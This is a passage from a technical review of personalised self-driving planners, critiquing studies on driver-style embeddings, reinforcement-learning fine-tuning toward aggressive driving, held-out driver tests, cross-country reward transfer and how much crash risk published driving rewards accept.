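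Two networks then learn to represent each driver as a list of numbers called an embedding. One takes the driver's questionnaire as input, and the other takes a short stretch of their driving. Training pulls the two embeddings together if they come from the same person and pushes them apart if they don't. Afterwards, the questionnaire alone is enough to produce an embedding, so the planner can adapt to someone whose driving nobody has recorded. Two people who give the same answers therefore get the same driving.

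Wang and colleagues build their planner on SimLingo, an existing network that predicts points for the car to follow. They add a component that adjusts the resulting speed and steering, and train it by reinforcement learning. The network proposes four actions for the same situation, a reward function scores them, and training makes the actions that score above the group's average more likely.

For long-term habits, the reward measures how closely the planner's action matches the driver's recorded action. To make the planner respond to the driver embedding, the team also swaps in the embedding of the least similar driver and rescales the recorded action by the ratio of the two drivers' averages. This step treats a timid driver as a scaled-down bold driver, but a real timid driver might refuse a gap that a bold driver would take. The published formula inverts the ratio, presumably because of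 a misprint, so swapping in a timid driver's embedding would make the action bolder.

Instructions such as "I'm late for work" act through a second reward:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Efficiency falls as the car's speed moves away from a preferred speed. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits and 0 otherwise. A large language model proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each instruction and scenario, within bounds that the team set for each style. Experts then refine its proposals.

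This second reward uses none of the 30 drivers' trade-offs. Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) object in *PersonaDrive* that such a reward reflects the language model's assumptions about a style, not measurements of people driving in it. The readable numbers are also used only during training. When the car drives, the network receives the instruction as text, and nothing guarantees that it will keep to the threshold used to train it.

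Wang and colleagues tuned the planner to 25 of the drivers and held out the other five. They grouped all 30 by their recorded driving, then checked how often the planner's driving for a given person fell into that person's group. It did so on 11 of 12 routes (92 per cent) for each of two training drivers and on 10 of 12 (83 per cent) for each of two held-out drivers. Ten evaluators also rated the resemblance out of ten, giving 8.7 and 8.3 for the two training drivers and 7.8 and 8.0 for the two held-out drivers.

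It's encouraging that the planner did nearly as well for people it wasn't trained on, but two drivers is a very small sample. The group measure is also easy to meet, because the planner only has to match the right type of driver, not the individual.

### Rewarding resemblance to aggressive driving

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) rely on fine-tuning alone in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their system, TrajHF, comes partly from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. TrajHF starts with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps, so different noise gives different trajectories for the same scene.

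Li and colleagues needed clips of aggressive driving to make the planner more aggressive. Labelling clips by hand was inefficient, so they took moments when a human driver had taken over from the car and sorted them into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They used these classes to find similar situations in larger driving logs. Rules then picked out the moments when the driver acted, and inspectors checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving. They report the number of clips but not the number of drivers, so a few bold drivers could have supplied most of them.

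For each scene, the model generates eight trajectories and earns a reward for each according to how close it is to the recorded aggressive one. Half of the reward depends on the average distance and half on the distance at the end. The program then compares the eight:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In a group of three, rewards of −1, −2 and −3 would give advantages of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Rewards of −11, −12 and −13 would give the same advantages, so training reinforces the best of a group just as strongly when the whole group is bad.

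The human feedback here is recorded driving, and the reward does not account for other road users. Suppose the recorded driver overtook a cyclist with a metre to spare. A trajectory one metre closer to the cyclist would hit them, yet it would earn a high reward because it is close to the recording. A trajectory that waits behind the cyclist might end 20 metres short of the recorded one and earn a very low reward.

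Training on such a narrow reward could damage the planner's general ability. To prevent this, Li and colleagues add a cloning loss. They keep a copy of the original model, sample trajectories from it, and penalise the new model if it makes those trajectories less likely. A weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

| Strength of cloning loss (α) | Average error on aggressive clips | Diversity of trajectories |
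|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.180 | 0.360 |
| 0.001 (main experiment) | 1.124 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 1.130 | 0.249 |

In the main experiment, the penalty was so weak that removing it changed almost nothing. The comparison also covers only aggressive clips, so it doesn't show whether the cloning loss preserved ordinary driving. On ordinary clips, the fine-tuned planner offered a narrower range of trajectories. Its average error fell from 1.04 to 0.91, but the error of the best trajectory in each set rose from 0.37 to 0.58.

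Five professional annotators who regularly label driving styles judged trajectories on 199 clips without knowing which model had produced each one. In 75 per cent of cases, they rated the fine-tuned planner as better than or tied with the original at matching the aggressive style, compared with 65 per cent for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The team had picked clips on which the original planner was far from the wanted style, so the improvement on typical clips is probably smaller.

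Li and colleagues report no safety score for the fine-tuned planner. They say that TrajHF preserves safety, citing a score of 93.95 out of 100 on NavSim, a benchmark that tests plans against recorded traffic. But they trained the model that earned this score without any Li Auto data, so its training included none of the aggressive clips.

One of their examples shows why they should have. Vulnerable road users and a parked vehicle are in the car's lane, and another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. The original planner stays behind the vulnerable road users, while the fine-tuned planner pulls into the oncoming lane to pass them. The annotators only had to decide which trajectory was more aggressive, and the fine-tuned planner's clearly is.

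### What a style score measures

A planner can only match a style that someone has defined, and several common definitions measure something other than style. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 real clips as aggressive, normal or conservative. The clips come from OpenScene, a dataset derived from nuPlan, and they report "over 16" drivers, which is few for data often used to represent human driving in general.

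They label each clip using rules about speed, acceleration and gaps, and separately using a vision-language model, which interprets video and text. A clip counts as aggressive if either method labels it that way, but as conservative only if both do. People check the doubtful cases. Because the labels apply to clips rather than drivers, the same driver can supply examples of all three styles.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that these labels mostly reflect speed and surroundings. The median speed in the conservative clips was 0.45 metres per second, and in 77.5 per cent of them the car was almost stationary. After accounting for the scene, they found that the label explained about 4 per cent of the variation in how harshly people accelerated and braked, and none of the variation in how close they came to others. A planner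 trained on these labels could therefore learn to treat being stuck in traffic as cautious driving.

In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the three labels with a slider from −1 to 1. They asked people to vary their style deliberately in a simulator, then trained a network to assign a style value to each action. Training uses the Bradley-Terry rule to compare which of two actions is more aggressive, not which is better. To save labour, they use a formula instead of human raters to make these comparisons. The formula gives a higher aggressiveness score for higher speed and more throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also increases as the car gets closer to it and strays further from the lane line.

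The planner learns to imitate driving with a given style value, so a passenger can change how the car drives by moving a slider. But a passenger who moves it up to save time also gets smaller gaps, because one number controls both. Liu and colleagues say the method could learn several separate values but would need more data to do so. They also found that the same value can seem mild in one situation and aggressive in another.

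Liu and colleagues' planner safely completed an average of 92.1 per cent of the distance in 20 random simulated scenarios, compared with 78.6 per cent for a planner with three fixed styles. They don't break this down by slider position, so the aggressive end may be much more dangerous than the average. They also don't say how many people drove, don't test on a driver left out of training, and measure the style match with the same style values that they trained. *StyleVLA* (2026), whose planner accepts five styles as written instructions, combines success, physical feasibility and adherence to the style into one score, so a better style match could hide a loss of safety.

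#### One style per person

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, do without types and treat each person as a separate style. For their Person2Drive benchmark, 50 people drove the same four one-kilometre routes in a simulator, two of them eight times and the other two twice. The repetition helps to distinguish a person's habits from chance. Dong and colleagues describe each drive by the ten measures that differ most between people, then compare two sets of drives:

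similarity = 1 / (1 + distance between the two distributions)

Drives by the same person had an average similarity of 0.94, and drives by different people 0.68.

The team then fine-tuned a planner for each person on their own driving, changing only the part of the network that outputs the trajectory. The average similarity between planner and person rose from 0.665 to 0.680. Planners improved for 84 per cent of people on one route and 76 per cent on another, but on this measure they were still no more similar to their drivers than two strangers are to each other. Participants in a 50-person study nevertheless preferred the personalised driving to the original, by 76 to 24 per cent on one route and 72 to 28 per cent on the other.

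Fine-tuning by driver type was worse than no fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned three planners on aggressive, normal and conservative driving and matched each person with the most similar one. The average similarity was 0.61 to 0.62, below the original planner's 0.665. This suggests that three types don't cover every driver, although the result may partly reflect how the team defined the types.

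Personalisation raised the driving score from 58.2 to 70.1 out of 100. This score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The success rate fell from 98.9 to 98.4 per cent. It presumably counts any drive that reaches the end, even with violations, since a planner that avoided violations on nearly every route would score far above 58.

The safety gain may have little to do with personal style. The original planner had learned from software-generated driving, so further training on any competent human's driving might have helped as much. The benchmark also doesn't test the method on a new person, because everyone in it supplied the data for their own planner.

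### Whether style can change while safety stays the same

The argument for separating style from safety is that there are usually many safe ways to drive. A car can take eight seconds or fifteen to reach the speed limit, and change lanes early or late on an empty road, without noticeably raising anyone's risk. If passengers differ mainly in the comfort and pace they like, a planner can satisfy them by choosing among these safe ways to drive.

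Srewa and colleagues asked 15 people to drive each simulator route three times, once conservatively, once neutrally and once aggressively. For a chosen style, their planner finds the two most similar scenes from those drives and uses the way people drove in them as examples. The planner's average speed was 19.8 per cent higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one, while the driving scores for all three styles stayed within 2.4 per cent of each other.

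Zheng and colleagues used six existing planners in place of human drivers. They measured how each planner's style changed the internal signals of a shared network, then added that change at different strengths. The harshest style raised their measure of hard acceleration, braking and jerk from 0.47 to 3.24, where 0 is the human level. The planner's NavSim score also rose, from 0.912 to 0.941 out of 1.

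This planner generates 16 trajectories, which the style can shape, and a selector that ignores style picks the one with the best predicted NavSim score. This design is sensible and helps keep the score high in every style, but the score then reflects the selector as well as the style.

The argument against adapting a planner to a driver's style is that following distance and the gaps a driver accepts are safety margins as well as part of that style. If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The rear car covers 10 metres before it reacts, then brakes at 6 m/s² and needs another 33 metres, so it uses up about 18 metres of the gap. Both a one-second gap (20 metres) and a two-second gap (40 metres) are enough. If worn tyres limit the rear car to 5 m/s², it uses up 25 metres, and only the two-second gap prevents a crash.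 Both styles would appear equally safe in a test without worn tyres.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows the same weakness. All six original planners kept larger gaps than human drivers, but every style derived from them kept smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether their method can control the gap separately, and say that finding out will require a simulator with denser traffic that reacts to the car.

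*Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner with three driving styles on a real low-speed vehicle, and the aggressive style left less room. The vehicle collided seven times in 180 trials. It succeeded in 95.0 per cent of trials in the moderate style and 88.3 per cent in the aggressive one. If the trials were divided evenly among the styles, that is 57 and 53 successes out of 60, a difference that could be due to chance.

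| Planner | Test | Gentlest style | Harshest style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, reward weights vary with style | Simulator | Driving score 82.7, success 71.6% | Driving score 79.5, success 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed reward weights | Simulator | Driving score 81.5, success 71.1% | Driving score 82.2, success 71.0% |
| Hao and colleagues | Recorded traffic | No-collision score 98.2 | No-collision score 97.4 |
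| Han and colleagues | Real low-speed vehicle | Clearance 1.41 m | Clearance 0.94 m |
| Zheng and colleagues | Recorded traffic | NavSim score 0.903 | NavSim score 0.941 |

The two versions of the planner from Wang and colleagues give the most informative comparison because they use the same network and routes. The tests were closed-loop, so the planner's actions affected the situations it faced next. With fixed weights, the aggressive style was just as safe as the conservative one, but only 0.1 metres per second faster. When the weights varied with the style, the aggressive style was 1.5 metres per second faster, and its success rate was four points lower than the conservative style's.

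The results for individual drivers show the same pattern. Across the ten people Wang and colleagues list, the planner tended to score lower when its average speed was higher (a correlation of −0.75). An aggressive instruction can also add to the risk of an aggressive habit. On the emergency-braking routes, it lowered the score for one fast driver from 95.1 to 84.0, but for the most cautious driver only from 98.6 to 96.7. However, another fast driver's score fell by less than a point, and each of these scores comes from only three routes.

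#### When the pass mark moves

Some benchmarks make it easier for aggressive driving to pass. Hao and colleagues argue that people with different preferences define good driving differently, so their time-to-collision check requires 1.2 seconds for conservative driving, 1.0 for normal and 0.8 for aggressive. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, those times equal distances of 12, 10 and 8 metres. An aggressive plan can therefore leave a third less distance than a conservative plan must, and still get full marks. Wang and colleagues also lower the threshold in their training reward when the instruction is aggressive.

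If the pass threshold varies with driving style, the results can show whether the car drove as the passenger asked, but not whether it was equally safe in every style. To check that safety stayed constant, an auditor needs the results for every style under the same threshold and the time gaps that the car kept. Collision counts alone would not distinguish a one-second gap from a two-second gap.

Developers could test the assumption directly by fixing the minimum gaps for all styles and varying only comfort and pace, but none of these studies did so. Using the cautious driver's weight on closeness for every passenger would not be enough. In the merging example, that change stopped the aggressive driver's car from cutting in, but the car would still cut in for a passenger whose weight on time was above 1.5.

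## Test the reward on drivers who were left out

Many studies of personalised planners test them on the people who supplied the training data. A developer who wants to use a reward for other drivers needs results from drivers whose data wasn't used to fit it. The conclusions those results can support depend on which data the developer held back.

### What to hold back

| Held back | Still shared with the training data | What a good result supports |
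|---|---|---|
| Scenes or trips | The drivers, the roads and the traffic | Predicting the same drivers at other moments |
| Whole drivers | The mix of types, the roads and the traffic | Use for new people from the same population |
| A whole driver type | The roads and the traffic | Use for people who make different trade-offs |
| A city or country | Perhaps nothing | Use in the new place, whatever the cause of any difference |

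Ziebart and colleagues held back some trips by the same taxi drivers they trained on, while *Drive My Way* held back five of its 30 people. Holding back a whole type of driver takes more planning, because the developer first has to sort the drivers by type, using data other than the test scenes. Sorting by speed can misclassify drivers in heavy traffic as cautious. A simulator avoids this problem because every driver can face the same merges.

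The number of held-out drivers usually matters more than the number of scenes, because one person's merges resemble each other. A standard formula from survey statistics converts them into an equivalent number of independent merges:

independent equivalent = total merges / [1 + (merges per driver − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two merges by the same driver. If ρ is 0.3, 1,000 merges give about as much information as 16 independent merges when they come from five drivers, and about as much as 149 when they come from 50 drivers.

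Information about the held-out drivers can also leak into the test. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-Max* that a recording may end just before a red light, or in a junction where the driver stopped to let others pass. A planner given this end point as its destination gets a hint about when to stop.

Scaling causes a subtler error. Huang and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset, which works well within one dataset. But if the top speed is 45 metres per second in one country's recordings and 25 in another's, and the developer rescales speed separately in each, the same weight rewards an extra metre per second 1.8 times as much in the slower country. The developer has to use the original scale whenever the weights are applied to new data.

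### Direct use, recalibration and local training

A developer can apply the existing reward unchanged (direct use), keep part of it and refit the rest to a little data from the new group (recalibration), or fit a new reward to data from the new group alone (local training). Comparing all three on the same test drivers shows how much performance the existing reward loses and how much local data it takes to recover it. The planner, features and candidate trajectories should stay the same across all three. The test should exclude drivers whose data was used for recalibration or local training.

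In the merging example, suppose a developer has the aggressive driver's reward and wants to use it for cautious drivers. To recalibrate it, the developer keeps its weight of 1 on seconds saved and refits only the weight on closeness, which becomes about −7.7.

| Reward used for cautious drivers | Wait | Merge gently | Cut in | Typical probability of the driver's actual choice | Seconds worth one unit of closeness |
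|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, direct use | 7% | 29% | 64% | 13% | 2 |
| Aggressive, recalibrated | 56% | 41% | 3% | 43% | 7.7 |
| Cautious, local training | 59% | 36% | 5% | 44% | 10 |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | None |

The typical probability is a geometric mean, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. Direct use does worse than guessing, so guessing is worth including in the table as a baseline.

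Recalibration looks almost as good as local training here, but the two rewards lead to different decisions in other merges. The recalibrated planner would accept one more unit of closeness to save 8.5 seconds, but a cautious driver would not. To reveal such differences, the test needs merges with several combinations of time saved and closeness, including combinations that were rare in the original data.

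### Measure likeness and safety separately

A planner can improve on a test against recorded data and still drive worse. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) held out each of nuPlan's four cities in turn and fine-tuned a planner on the other three. Their recorded-data (open-loop) test measured the farthest the plan moved sideways from the line of its starting lane. When Singapore was held out, fine-tuning cut that distance from 8.64 to 5.60 metres.

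When the planner drove in simulation among cars that reacted to it, its overall score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. The closed-loop score dropped in all four cities, and the drop was significant in three.

Sideways distance is a poor measure of driving because a parked car gets a perfect score of zero. Two other adaptation methods in the study benefited from this flaw. One produced similar plans for very different scenes, and the other moved the car only 12 metres in eight seconds.

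Similarity to human drivers is a better measure, but it can also be misleading. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for simulated Singapore traffic. They cloned one from recordings of Singapore driving and trained the other without human data by self-play, in which copies of one policy share the road and learn by trial and error.

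The cloned policy had a realism score of 0.70 and reached its destination 55 per cent of the time. The self-play policy scored between 0.65 and 0.70 but reached its destination about 99 per cent of the time. On realism alone, the cloned policy looks slightly better, even though it failed on almost half its trips.

That realism score compares speeds, accelerations and gaps with those in local recordings, but it also includes collisions and road departures, which count double. A planner can therefore become less safe without lowering its score if it also drives more like the local drivers. It's more useful to report how closely the planner matches the held-out drivers' speeds and gaps separately from its collisions, road departures and short times to collision, using the same thresholds for every driver type. Matching speeds and gaps can't replace the collision results, because safe driving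 doesn't show how strongly a driver wants to avoid a crash.

Adaptation may also make the planner worse at what it could already do. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on 20 scenes from a new Japanese district. Without safeguards, its sideways error rose by 17 to 38 metres in total across the four original areas. Mixing in 200 scenes from those areas limited the increase to 0.9 metres. If the same version of a planner will serve both old and new drivers, the developer should retest it on the old ones after recalibration.

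### One shared reward for 100 American drivers

Huang and colleagues compared personal rewards with a shared one for 100 vehicles filmed on US Highway 101. Half of the vehicles changed lanes in the footage. For each vehicle, they fitted a personal reward to 35 five-second stretches of driving and tested it on 15 others. They fitted the shared reward to 150 stretches from 20 vehicles and tested it on the same 15 stretches per vehicle.

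Prediction error was the distance between the driver's predicted and actual positions after five seconds. It averaged 2.07 metres with a personal reward and 2.68 metres with the shared one, a statistically significant difference. The error was 4.50 metres with standard formulas for following and lane changing, and 4.99 metres with an assumption of constant velocity.

Some of the rewards' lead over the formulas comes from how they were scored. Huang and colleagues scored each reward on the best of its three most likely trajectories but scored the formulas on a single trajectory, which is all a planner can follow on the road.

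The gap between the personal and shared rewards is also hard to interpret. Each vehicle was on camera for only 50 to 70 seconds, so fifty stretches of five seconds must overlap. If they start at equal intervals, neighbouring stretches share about four seconds, and over 90 per cent of the test stretches have a neighbour in the training set. The personal rewards were therefore tested mostly on driving that was also in the training data, which probably makes them look better than they would on driving from another day.

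A minute of driving is also too little to distinguish a driver's preferences from the effects of their surroundings. A reward learned from someone who spent the whole minute behind a slow lorry would put little value on speed.

The shared reward had no such advantage, unless its 20 vehicles were among the 100 in the test, which the paper doesn't specify. If most of them weren't, the error of 2.68 metres is a fairly encouraging sign for using the reward on new drivers on the same road at the same time of day.

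The main test used the surrounding cars' recorded paths, which a real planner doesn't know in advance. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with forecasts, the error rose to 2.32 metres for the personal rewards and 2.72 for the shared one. The personal rewards' advantage shrank by about a third, apparently because most of them put a lot of weight on closeness to other cars, which depends on where those cars will be.

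This makes the shared reward look more robust, but only when it is learned from recorded traffic. When the team used forecasts for learning as well, the shared reward's error rose to 3.16 metres, while the personal rewards' error stayed at 2.35 metres.

The experiment can't show whether either kind of reward is safe. The test was open-loop, so no prediction could cause a crash. Huang and colleagues had also fixed the crash weight at −10 by hand.

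They also didn't test one driver's personal reward on another driver. The 100 rewards allow 9,900 such pairings, and testing them would show how much worse a reward performs when it is used for a different person. Sorting the pairs by how differently the two people drive would then use the same data to test transfer across driver types.

### From German motorways to China and the United States

*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to testing a reward across countries. Lu, Shen and colleagues trained a model on the German highD recordings, then used it for Chinese motorway traffic and the American drivers in NGSIM.

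Their method splits the model into two parts. A neural network, which they call the driving archetype, turns a situation and a possible action into 12 numbers that stand for what the driver can expect to follow. A set of 12 local weights gives the importance of each number:

value of an action = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + w₁₂ψ₁₂

Here each ψ is an output of the archetype and each w is a local weight. Lu and colleagues set every weight to 1 while they fitted the archetype to the German data. For each new country, they froze the archetype and refitted only the weights, using 1.33 per cent of the Chinese data and 2.2 per cent of the American data. If those shares refer to distance driven, they come to about 87 and 111 kilometres.

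The table gives the errors in time to collision, compared with the recordings.

| Model | Error in China | Error in the USA |
|---|---|---|
| German model, direct use | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| German model, recalibrated | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| Local network, 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Local network, 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

On these figures, a little local data makes a great difference, and recalibration beats a network trained on far more local data. But that network has a different design, so to show that the German archetype helps, Lu and colleagues would need to train their own model from scratch on the same 1.33 or 2.2 per cent.

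#### What the archetype carries with it

Each ψ is an expected total over the future, so it depends on how other drivers react. An archetype learned in Germany therefore includes expectations about German traffic. It would be better suited to transfer if it held only what drivers everywhere have in common.

In the example of edging into a stream of cars, getting in is worth 4 points and staying put is worth 2. Suppose the developer takes the archetype from the city where people give way nine times in ten and uses it in the city where they give way three times in ten. The archetype's estimate is frozen at nine in ten, so recalibration can match local behaviour only by cutting the weight on getting in from 4 to 1.33. The model then predicts most local choices correctly, but its reward implies that the drivers hardly want to get in.

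The reverse move is more dangerous. If the archetype comes from the city where drivers give way less often, recalibration in the other city raises the weight from 4 to 12. At a local junction where only three in ten drivers give way, the model still assigns edging forward 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points, so it pushes in where a real driver would wait.

The method is also only loosely "inverse reinforcement learning". Lu and colleagues train the network to match recorded accelerations, so the method resembles behaviour cloning with 12 adjustable numbers. It's therefore doubtful that the local weights measure what drivers want.

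#### Culture or congestion

Lu and colleagues attribute the differences between countries to driving culture, but the cars were also travelling at different speeds. Most of the German cars were going 54 to 162 km/h, and most of the Chinese and American cars 0 to 90 km/h. The Chinese recordings come from a dataset built around congestion. The comparison can't rule out that a German commuter in a traffic jam would drive much like the Chinese drivers in this study.

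The same problem affects the driving styles, which are defined by speed and acceleration. The "conservative" drivers in China averaged 2.3 metres per second (about 8 km/h), so most of them were probably in a queue. A fairer test would match German and Chinese scenes by speed and traffic density before comparing the drivers.

Their measure of time to collision is unusual too. For each neighbouring vehicle, they divide the distance by the absolute difference in speed, separately along and across the road, and add the two results. They then average these sums over up to eight neighbours. A car 30 metres ahead that is pulling away at 3 metres per second contributes ten seconds, although the two cars will not collide. Imminent collisions also can't be seen in the average, because if one neighbour is a second from impact and seven others are at 30 seconds, the result is about 26 seconds.

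Some of the reported errors are inconsistent. For the American drivers, the text describes errors as much larger with direct use than with recalibration, but the acceleration error it gives for direct use is smaller (0.40 against 0.46). Two example drives, one in China and one in the United States, have identical average acceleration errors of 0.0054 and 0.0117. The errors for forward speed and forward acceleration are also identical within each country, which is implausible for two different quantities. These may be copying mistakes, but they make the exact figures hard to rely on.

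The paper uses the same datasets for training and as ground truth for validation, and it describes no separate group of test drivers. The recalibrated model may therefore have been trained on some of the drivers used to test it.

Even a perfect match with local drivers wouldn't show that the reward is safe. If local drivers leave a one-second gap and the German model leaves two seconds, recalibration scores best when it halves the gap. Lu and colleagues don't report whether there were collisions or near misses, so their results can't show whether adopting local margins made the car more dangerous.

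### Policies that change cities

Two studies from 2026 measure how self-driving cars perform in a new city. Both test policies rather than learned rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward transfer.

Wang and colleagues cloned one driving policy from recordings made in Boston and another from recordings made in Singapore, using 3,200 nine-second recordings (eight hours of driving) for each. Each policy then controlled all the moving vehicles in simulated scenes. Vehicles using the Boston policy reached their destination on 56 per cent of trips in Boston and 42 per cent in Singapore. With the Singapore policy, the figures were 55 per cent in Singapore and 37 per cent in Boston.

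Cars in Singapore drive on the left. In one Boston scene, a car under the Singapore policy drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four cars in the scene collided, and none reached its destination.

The side of the road explains little of the overall drop in success, though. When the researchers mirrored the maps so that traffic kept to the familiar side, success rose by less than two percentage points in each direction of transfer. Most failures involved leaving the road or running out of time. In other scenes, the car misjudged an interaction with other traffic, for example by entering a junction without yielding or running into a slower car ahead.

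Both policies also failed on almost half their trips in the setting they were trained in. They were weak planners to begin with, so the size of their drops in performance may not carry over to a production system.

The team then adapted the Boston policy by self-play on Singapore's map. They used rough information such as speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings from Singapore. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. They also penalised the policy for departing from the actions the Boston drivers would probably have taken. Success in Singapore rose from 42 per cent to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on the version.

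This supports the general case for rewards over policies. The researchers used the same simple reward in every city and let the policy learn to earn it on the new roads. But they wrote that reward by hand, and it has no term for gaps, comfort or time saved. A cautious driver and an aggressive one could both agree with it, so it avoids the problem of driver type.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained self-play policies without human demonstrations. One policy trained only on maps of American cities and had never seen left-hand traffic. In Singapore it scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy follows the direction of the lanes instead of keeping to a memorised side of the road.

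They randomised the vehicles' handling, the reward weights and the surrounding traffic during training, and credit this variety for the result. This could plausibly explain why their policy coped when the cloned ones did not, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

Each score comes from about 100 scenarios, so the near tie shows there was no large loss, but the policies may still differ slightly. The city affected the scores more than the training data did. Every policy had its lowest safety score in Las Vegas, averaging 0.54, compared with 0.83 in Singapore. Comparing one planner's results in two cities therefore can't show how well it transfers, so an auditor needs to compare the transferred planner with a local one in the same city.

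### When other drivers give way less

The same merge can be safe or cause a crash, depending on how the driver behind reacts. Suppose a car merges at 20 metres per second, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second until the driver behind brakes.

If that driver reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s², the cars come 9.2 metres closer before their speeds match, leaving a gap of 5.8 metres. If the driver takes two and a half seconds to react, or brakes after one second at only 1 m/s², the cars collide. In all three cases the time to collision at the moment of merging is three seconds, so a check at that moment would pass the merge under the threshold of about one second used in some driving benchmarks.

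The learned reward also depends on an assumption about how neighbouring drivers behave. Huang and colleagues simulate the cars behind with a formula in which every driver wants a one-second gap and regards 3 m/s² as comfortable braking. They then removed these reactions, so that the other cars kept to their recorded paths whatever happened. The shared reward fitted its training scenes slightly better, but its error on the test scenes rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. The error of the personal rewards rose only from 2.07 to 2.15 metres.

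Their explanation is that cars that never react make many ordinary manoeuvres look like crashes. The fit is then wrong about which options the driver had. The opposite error seems just as possible, because a formula that makes neighbouring cars yield too readily would make some dangerous manoeuvres look like safe options that the driver turned down.

Another of their tests suggests that courtesy matters more when drivers share a reward. Removing the feature that measures how hard other cars must brake raised the shared reward's error to 3.41 metres, compared with 2.20 metres for the personal rewards.

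#### Testing with less obliging traffic

Self-play can hide a policy's reliance on other cars cooperating, because every car has learned to cooperate with copies of itself. Wang and colleagues checked for this by letting their adapted policy control one car while the others replayed recorded human driving. The policy succeeded less often than in self-play but still did much better than the unadapted policy. They attribute the drop to some merges having relied on the other car making room.

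They also mixed policies from separate training runs, and success barely changed. This test was much easier because all the policies had learned from the same Boston drivers and the same reward.

Replayed traffic is a useful check, but it is unrealistic because recorded cars don't react to the planner. They never make room, so the test penalises a planner that relies on other drivers to do so. They also don't brake when the planner slows earlier than the original driver did, and may hit it from behind. *TerraZero*'s safety scores also come from replayed traffic, so they don't show how its policies would handle nearby drivers who react late.

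Charraut and colleagues include a tool in V-Max for testing planners against adversarial vehicles, which are designed to cause trouble. These tests can expose weaknesses that ordinary traffic seldom reveals, but they can't estimate how often a car would crash in another city, where most drivers are less patient but aren't trying to cause trouble.

A developer could instead keep the reward the same and gradually change how the surrounding drivers behave. Simulated drivers behind the car might give way on 90, 60 or 30 per cent of merges, with reaction times from one to three seconds. The developer should also run each setting twice, once with the planner's old predictions of other drivers and once with predictions based on local recordings. If the collisions appear only with the old predictions, the reward is probably not the cause.

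#### The missing closed-loop study

No published closed-loop study seems to fit a reward to one type of driver, use it for another and count the collisions. Huang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues study human driving but don't count collisions. The studies of Boston, Singapore and other cities measure safety in simulation, but they test policies rather than rewards and change the roads along with the drivers.

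A developer could run the experiment in existing simulators. It needs at least two rewards, one learned from the original drivers and one from the new group. The developer should test a car using each reward in both the original traffic and the new traffic, with the same roads, features and safety filter. They should run every combination with the filter on and again with it off, since a good filter could hide a dangerous reward.

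Suppose a car using the original reward has one collision per 1,000 merges in the traffic where that reward was learned and six in the new traffic, while a car using the local reward has five in the new traffic. Most of the increase then comes from the traffic, and switching to the local reward would prevent only one of the six collisions. If the car using the local reward had only one collision in the new traffic, the original reward would be the main problem.

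Collisions this rare take many trials to measure. Even 300 independent merges without a collision would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a collision rate of one in 100. The test should therefore also count near misses, by recording the smallest gap in each merge and the hardest braking the automated car forces on another driver.

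## Check how much risk the reward accepts and set limits it cannot override

Collisions are too rare to count quickly. But an auditor can calculate how many a reward would allow before anyone drives a car with it, using only the reward's scores for a few outcomes. The results for published driving rewards have been alarming, which is a good reason to make some safety decisions without using the reward.

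### The indifference test

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare three versions of a trip. The car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. A sensible reward ranks success first, staying parked second and the crash last. There must then be a probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

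reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash)

The reward favours driving whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 − p.

One of the rewards Knox and colleagues checked comes from a 2018 planner for crossing junctions. It subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. They assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds.

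| Outcome | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

So p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, and crossing scores higher unless the chance of a crash is above 16.5 per cent. At that level the car makes about five safe crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward allows a collision every 110 metres.

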